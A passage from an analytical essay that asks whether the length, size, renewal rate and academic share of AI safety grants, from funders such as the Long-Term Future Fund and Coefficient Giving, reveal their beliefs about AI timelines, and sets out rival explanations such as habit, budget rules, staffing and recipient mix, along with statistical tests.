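The size of these grants adds little information beyond their length. The median six-month grant was $41,000, or $82,000 a year, and the median one-year grant was about $72,000. In both cases the fund was mostly paying one person's living and research costs. The average grant of $38,000 therefore covers about half a year of one person's time, so small size and short length shouldn't be counted as separate signs of urgency.

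A grant may not reflect the managers' average view. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund tends to approve an application if one manager is very excited about it and the others are neutral. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the report, has forecast some of the shortest timelines discussed earlier in his work for the AI Futures Project, but his influence on any particular grant would be very hard to detect in the list.

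There is less evidence about the Long-Term Future Fund's present terms. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a funder that began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a description that matches the fund. This funder gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but it is in a "transitional period" that may delay payments. A gap between two grants to the same researcher in 2026 may therefore reflect such a delay.

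### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems and people with different goals can cooperate. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) allowed projects of up to two years, or up to 12 months and £100,000 for early-career researchers. The foundation's previous grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. Without the grants' lengths, the median grant could be £150,000 a year for one year or £75,000 a year for two.

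Projects could last up to two years and start as late as a year after the application deadline, so some results might not appear until three years after the researcher applied. The foundation also preferred research that would still be relevant to future AI systems. Its 2026 call with Schmidt Sciences kept the two-year limit, although many forecasters had shortened their timelines since the earlier call.

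### Renewals and academic awards

The renewal rate is the measure most likely to show that these funders support people for longer than a single grant lasts. By its 2024 report, the Long-Term Future Fund had supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. Sviatoslav Chalnev received six months of funding for interpretability research in July 2023 and another six months in April 2024 to continue it. The fund made separate grants to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 approved another $220,000 for a year. Its managers could have stopped funding him at any of these points.

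These examples can't be used to estimate a renewal rate, because researchers who were renewed several times are easier to notice than those who weren't. Of the recipients in the fund's 2024 report, 25 asked to be anonymous and 13 asked for no public report. Together they received about a quarter of the money. If an anonymous researcher got a second grant, the list would show two anonymous entries with nothing to link them, so the public record gives only a minimum number of renewals.

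For Coefficient Giving, the main difficulty is missing end dates. Redwood's two-year award came less than a year after its $36 million grant. The new award is an ordinary renewal if the earlier grant was for one year, but if that grant was for two or three, it is closer to what the governance call describes as a "top up", an early addition for a project that is going well. A high renewal rate could also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisation encourages its strongest recipients to ask for more.

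Multi-year academic awards make up between zero and about 3% of the money in the list of 111 Long-Term Future Fund grants. No grant with a stated length lasts more than a year. The upper figure counts a $115,000 grant towards a master's degree at New York University, for which no length is stated. Because the fund mostly supports individuals, one would expect a low share regardless of how soon its managers expect advanced AI.

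At Coefficient Giving, the share varies by programme. Rose and Bergal explain that the capacity-building programme is unlikely to pay for an academic laboratory's general research, because it exists to bring people into the field. The technical call, by contrast, invited new professors to apply. Nobody can calculate a single figure for the whole organisation because grant lengths are missing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy also support AI safety organisations, and either could offer longer or shorter terms. Coefficient Giving's staff have described how their beliefs changed, and those statements are better evidence of its timeline than its grants are. Its grants have changed most visibly in size and in how quickly staff approve them, and both changes have other likely causes.

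## Separating beliefs about timing from other causes of short and long grants

The four measures look like this for the three groups of funders:

| Measure | Public agencies | Science philanthropies | Effective-altruist funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | UK AISI: 6–24 months recommended, or 4–6 if it pays directly. ARIA's Safeguarded AI: 10–30 months for software and cybersecurity teams. NIH's R01: usually 4–5 years | Schmidt Sciences: 1–3 years for AI safety projects, 3 years for AI2050 fellows | Long-Term Future Fund: median of 6 months. Coefficient Giving: usually up to 2 years for a project, 3 years for Epoch AI |
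| Size | Alignment Project: about £450,000 on average. ARIA: £2–2.8 million a year per cybersecurity team | Schmidt Sciences: up to $5 million or more per project, about $190,000 a year per AI2050 fellow | Long-Term Future Fund: about $38,000 on average. Coefficient Giving: $50,000 to $5 million in its technical call |
| Renewal rate | Unknown for AI safety | Unknown | Unknown, though some researchers have had several grants in a row |
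| Multi-year academic share | Unknown | AI2050: none of the money in 2024, nearly all in 2025 (three-year cut-off) | Long-Term Future Fund: 0–3%. Coefficient Giving: unknown |

Grant length varies more within each group of funders than between groups. Public grants range from four months to five years and effective-altruist ones from a few months to three years, so we can't tell from the columns which group expects advanced AI sooner. The table also mixes limits from calls for proposals with the terms of actual awards, because few funders publish both.

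Even a clear difference between two funders' grants could have several causes unrelated to AI. These causes affect the data in different ways, so good enough records can help tell them apart.

### Habit

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a non-profit that studies foundations, investigated why they so rarely give general support for two years or more. For *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020) surveyed 168 chief executives and 105 programme officers at American foundations that give at least $5 million a year, as well as 212 heads of non-profits. They also analysed interviews with 24 foundations that give more of this support than usual.

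In the center's data for the ten years before the pandemic, 57% of grants lasted at least two years, but only 12.4% were multi-year general support. The second figure is low because only 21% of grants were general support. About 59% of those were multi-year, compared with 56% of other grants.

Most of the chief executives (63%) wanted to give multi-year general support to more of their recipients. But among those whose foundations already gave some, 81% expected the share to stay the same over the next year. Buteau and colleagues found no common obstacle. Among foundations that gave none, most chief executives hadn't considered it because it didn't fit the foundation's approach. One explained that the founder had not envisioned such grants.

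Of 109 chief executives whose foundations gave this support or soon would, 21 had faced barriers, and six of those mentioned concerns about being less able to respond to new needs. A funder worried about AI might say something similar, but this concern is a reason to keep commitments short in any field.

The survey is imperfect evidence of habit, because only 28% of the chief executives responded and "it doesn't fit" may be a polite way to avoid giving a reason. Non-profit heads most often suspected that foundations didn't trust them and wanted to keep control.

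Habit is easiest to recognise when a funder keeps the same terms even though the subject, recipient or year changes. The Hewlett Foundation's *Center for Effective Philanthropy* (2007) records a $1 million grant over 24 months to the organisation that later ran the survey. The foundation's entries for 2017 and 2021 list the same amount and term.

Coefficient Giving may have a similar habit, since its forecasting call had the same range of grant lengths as its earlier technical call. The simpler explanation is that staff reused a familiar range, although the same belief about AI could have produced both, since the subjects are related.

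### Budget rules

In 2025 the US government changed when it commits money to many research grants, but not necessarily how long the research lasts. NIH used to approve most projects for several years but commit money for only about 12 months at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). NIH had no legal obligation to pay for the later years, although it usually did.

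NIH then began to commit the full amount at the start for many more projects. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges, estimates that NIH did this for 10% of its competitively awarded research project grants in fiscal year 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026.

For a five-year project that costs $500,000 a year, the change raises the first commitment from $500,000 to $2.5 million and the committed term from one year to five. Under the 70% rule, NIH's implied minimum median rises from 1.9 years to 9.7. But NIH said it made the change to spend less of each year's budget on projects begun in earlier years. *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026), an opinion article in The Scientist, adds that the White House budget office wants NIH to pay for most new awards this way.

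NSF made the same change to its graduate research fellowships. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks disruptions to American science funding, found that NSF committed about $258,000 per new fellowship in 2025, up from $112,000 in 2024. Both figures include money for existing fellows, so neither is the cost of one fellowship. The fellowships still provided three years of support, and the programme's payments to universities rose only from $216 million to $229 million. The number of new fellowships fell from 2,036 to 1,500. Grant Witness thinks the administration probably intended to support fewer students while appearing to spend the same amount.

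A new budget rule should therefore make committed amounts jump in many fields at once, while promised terms and yearly payments barely change. But it can also shorten promised terms, because a long grant paid upfront uses more of one year's budget. With $10 million to commit this year, an agency can start 20 projects at $500,000 a year if it pays annually, but only four if it has to commit five years of money to each. Congress worried that upfront funding would reduce the number of grants, and limited NIH's use of it in 2026 to the previous year's level.

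Politics can shorten actual terms too. NIH ended fewer than six grants midstream between 2012 and January 2025, according to a Supreme Court dissent cited by the Congressional Research Service. By April 2026 the government had terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million still unspent, although NIH later reinstated many of the grants it had terminated or paused. The terminations didn't come from a new forecast of advanced AI, but someone who measured actual terms might mistake them for a sudden loss of patience.

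In 2026 NSF released 12 calls worth over $1.5 billion across the sciences and engineering. It encouraged researchers to request longer grants, of up to five years, where the research justified it, and to make more use of its rapid short-term grants. Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* quotes a spokesperson who says that longer and larger awards reduce paperwork for researchers. Many forecasters were moving their dates for advanced AI closer at the time, so a simple comparison of grant lengths would suggest that NSF had come to expect it later.

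### What recipients need and whether funders know them

A single funder with the same beliefs about AI can offer grants of very different lengths in one call because recipients want to do different things. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call, for example, covered both quick grants for access to commercial AI models and start-up money for new laboratories.

Hiring is often the reason a recipient needs a long grant. One non-profit leader told Buteau and colleagues that it was very hard to commit to new employees with only 12 months of guaranteed funding, and that the organisation sometimes offered temporary jobs instead. If recipients' needs determine grant length, grants should cluster around the usual lengths of a doctorate and a postdoc, and the clusters should be similar at funders with different views of AI.

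A funder may also start with a short grant because it doesn't know the recipient, as Coefficient Giving does for governance work. Similarly, programme officers in the foundation survey most often mentioned the foundation's relationship with the recipient (31%) as a factor in deciding who should get multi-year general support.

Comparing each recipient's first grant with its later ones can help separate a funder's trust in the recipient from its beliefs about AI timing. If first grants last one year and repeat grants last three, and both lengths stay the same while forecasts of AI change, trust is the better explanation. If both get shorter at the same time, something other than trust has changed, and a new belief about AI timing becomes more plausible.

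### Uncertain income and too few staff

A fund that isn't sure it will exist next year can't safely promise two years of support. On 5 February 2025, a reader commented on Long-Term Future Fund (2024), the announcement of a grant round for early 2025, and quoted the application page as saying that the fund couldn't make grants that ended after 31 August 2025. Even a grant that started that day would have had to end within seven months. The same limit applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which isn't primarily an AI safety fund, so the reason seems more likely to have been administrative or financial than a belief about AI.

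If a funder's grants must all end by a fixed date, they should get shorter as that date approaches, and many should end just before it. If the grants were short because the funder expected advanced AI soon, there would be no reason for their end dates to bunch.

The Long-Term Future Fund has since decided to close. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers are stepping back, and that they think donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money well. A new Transformative AI Fund will support much of the same work, and some of the managers will continue to make grants elsewhere. Researchers who move to one of these funders will appear in the records as non-renewals at the Long-Term Future Fund and as new recipients at the other funder. An analyst should link these grants before drawing conclusions from a fall in renewals.

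A shortage of staff, by contrast, encourages longer grants. A team that supports 120 organisations has to consider 120 renewals a year if grants last one year, but only 40 if they last three. Half of the 24 interviewees at foundations that gave unusually large amounts of multi-year general support told Buteau and colleagues that this kind of support was easier and more efficient.

Coefficient Giving has good reason to save its staff's time. In a 2026 job advertisement, it described its global catastrophic risks teams as "acutely capacity-constrained" while they were allocating about $1 billion, and it wanted to hire more than ten people.

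*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by people recruiting grantmakers, reports that they extended an application deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied.

If a funder makes longer grants because it is short of staff, grants should lengthen as each grantmaker's workload grows, probably starting with recipients the funder already trusts. Grants should also lengthen in other fields where the funder is short of staff.

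### Different mixes of recipients

Two funders can have very different average grant lengths even if they treat every kind of recipient identically. Suppose both give universities three years and non-profits one year. One makes 80% of its grants to universities, and the other only 20%:

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 years

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 years

This is a composition effect. By the 70% rule, the two funders' average terms imply minimum medians of 5.1 and 2.7 years, even though any applicant would get the same term from either funder.

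The mix of recipients can even make a real difference between funders appear reversed. If the funder with many universities cuts its terms to 2.5 years for universities and nine months for non-profits, its average grant is still 2.15 years. That is nine months longer than the other funder's average, even though the first funder now gives each kind of recipient less time.

The usual remedy is to calculate both averages for the same mix of grants. If half of each funder's grants go to universities, the two funders in the original example both average two years. After the cuts, the averages are about 1.6 and 2.0 years, which correctly shows which funder gives less time.

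However, analysts should still report the mix of grantees separately, because a funder that expects advanced AI soon might act on that belief by supporting fewer universities. They should also ask why the mix changed, since the funder may have turned down more universities or fewer may have applied.

### Comparing like recipients

The most convincing comparison between two funders would use organisations that asked both for the same support in the same year. If a laboratory asked each funder for three years, and one offered three years while the other offered only one, the laboratory's needs can't explain the difference.

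Funders' general habits could also explain why one gives shorter AI grants than another, so it helps to compare their grants in another field. Suppose one funder gives two-year grants to AI laboratories and three-year grants to chemistry laboratories, while a second gives three-year and four-year grants. The first funder's AI grants are a year shorter than the second's, but so are its chemistry grants, which suggests that the funders' views on AI aren't the reason.

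This test requires the promised term, the decision date, the yearly amount, the kind of recipient and whether the funder had supported it before. The length each applicant requested would also help, but funders rarely publish it. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, including one for a six-month research stipend. The fund fictionalised these applications to protect the applicants, so they can't be matched with another funder's decisions.

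Matching also requires many grants. Sorting them by four kinds of recipient, three size bands and whether they are first or repeat grants produces 24 categories. The 71 Long-Term Future Fund grants with stated lengths would average only about three per category, and each would still have to be matched with a grant from another funder.

### Following one funder as its beliefs change

Comparing a single funder's grants over time removes most of the lasting differences between funders, such as their legal form and preferred kind of recipient. This requires a public statement that the funder's timeline has changed, a reasonably precise date for the change, and enough similar grants before and after it. ARIA's change of course on Safeguarded AI met the first two requirements, but the programme's fixed end date would have shortened new grants anyway.

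Coefficient Giving is a better candidate because it makes many grants and its staff have written about their shorter timelines. But much else changed at about the same time. In 2025 it increased its total giving by over 50%, brought in an almost entirely new leadership team and more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. In 2026 it reported that it had made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks that year. Any of these changes could have affected the length of its grants.

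Difference-in-differences, the method Azoulay and colleagues applied to HHMI investigators, can remove some of these influences. Here it would compare changes in a funder's AI grants with changes in its grants in a field where AI timing matters less. Suppose a funder's AI grants to universities shorten from 2.5 years to 2.0 after it announces a shorter timeline, while its health research grants to universities shorten from 2.5 years to 2.2. A general change probably explains 0.3 years of the fall in AI grant length, and the new timeline might explain the other 0.2. The calculation assumes that without the announcement, grant length in both fields would have changed by the same amount.

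Detecting an effect this small requires many grants. If grant lengths have a standard deviation of 0.8 years, a study needs about 40 grants before and 40 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-year change at the usual 5% significance level. For a change of 0.2 years, it needs about 250 before and 250 after, and more when the health grants are included, because their lengths also vary randomly.

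The analyst should also write down beforehand which grants would get shorter if funders expected advanced AI sooner. Otherwise, any change in length could be counted as support for a shorter timeline, and the test couldn't fail. For example, Coefficient Giving's three-year renewal for Epoch AI could reflect patience or a hurry to help Epoch hire people.

### One call with five backers

Five funders (Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org) backed the 2026 call on interacting AI agents, which offered grants of one to two years. A researcher who recorded that length as each funder's own choice would find that all five had identical time horizons, but only because they had issued a joint call.

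The joint limit falls between the three years Schmidt Sciences allows when it acts alone and the 18 months ARIA allows for work on trust between agents. The subject of the call or a compromise between the backers explains this better than beliefs about timing, unless Schmidt Sciences had come to expect advanced AI sooner and ARIA had come to expect it later.

The published answers to applicants' questions could also lead coders to record the wrong grant length. The limit is two years, but one answer from the Cooperative AI Foundation describes flexible funding over about three years. Schmidt Sciences wrote the answers, so the sentence may be left over from one of its other programmes.

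A joint call is most useful for comparing the projects that each backer chooses. All the applicants responded to the same invitation at the same time, so if one backer consistently picked one-year projects and another picked two-year ones, the wording of the call couldn't explain the difference. The comparison requires a list of awards with the backer, length and recipient of each, and preferably the proposals that each backer turned down. The backers planned to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026.

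There may be too few awards for a clear answer. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* puts total funding at about $10 million. That would pay for ten projects at $1 million or 33 at $300,000, so the average backer might fund between two and seven. If four of one backer's five projects ran for two years and two of another's five did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

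The backers may also choose projects for reasons that happen to affect length. Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation each published one of the three papers that inspired the call, and each may prefer work that continues its own. Individual backers can also add conditions, such as Schmidt Sciences' 10% limit on overheads, which might lead some universities to prefer money from another backer and so change the academic share.

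### Why a dozen funders aren't enough

A regression, a statistical method, could estimate how grant length varies with each funder's stated timeline while holding other factors constant. Even if it included every available grant, the estimate would be limited by the number of funders. For example, 1,000 grants from 12 funders that have each published a median date would provide only 12 timelines. Another 1,000 grants from the same funders would make the estimates of their average grant lengths more precise, but would not show how funders with other timelines behave.

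With 12 funders and no other factors, the correlation between timeline and average grant length has to be at least 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Adding one variable for each of the six rival causes (habit, budget rules, recipients' needs, untested recipients, uncertain income and staff shortages) leaves only four degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating the error. The remaining correlation would then have to be at least 0.81, and a real but moderate effect would probably fall short of that.

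The funders' characteristics also tend to be correlated. Effective-altruist funders are more likely than other funders to publish short timelines, and some of them mostly support individuals and new organisations. If the stated timeline had a correlation of 0.9 with the share of grants going to such recipients, including both in the regression would more than double the standard error of the timeline's estimated effect. Leaving out the recipient share would make the estimate look more precise, but the estimate would then include some of the effect of recipient type.

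Testing four measures also increases the risk of a false positive. If timelines had no effect and the measures were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one appeared significant at the 5% level. Trying both cut-offs for multi-year awards, or several assumptions about missing terms, could raise that chance further.

A larger sample of funders would reduce these problems, but either patience or beliefs about AI could still lead a funder to the same choices. Ten similar applicants who approached the same two funders would be more informative than hundreds of unmatched grants, especially if the funders disclosed what each applicant had requested.
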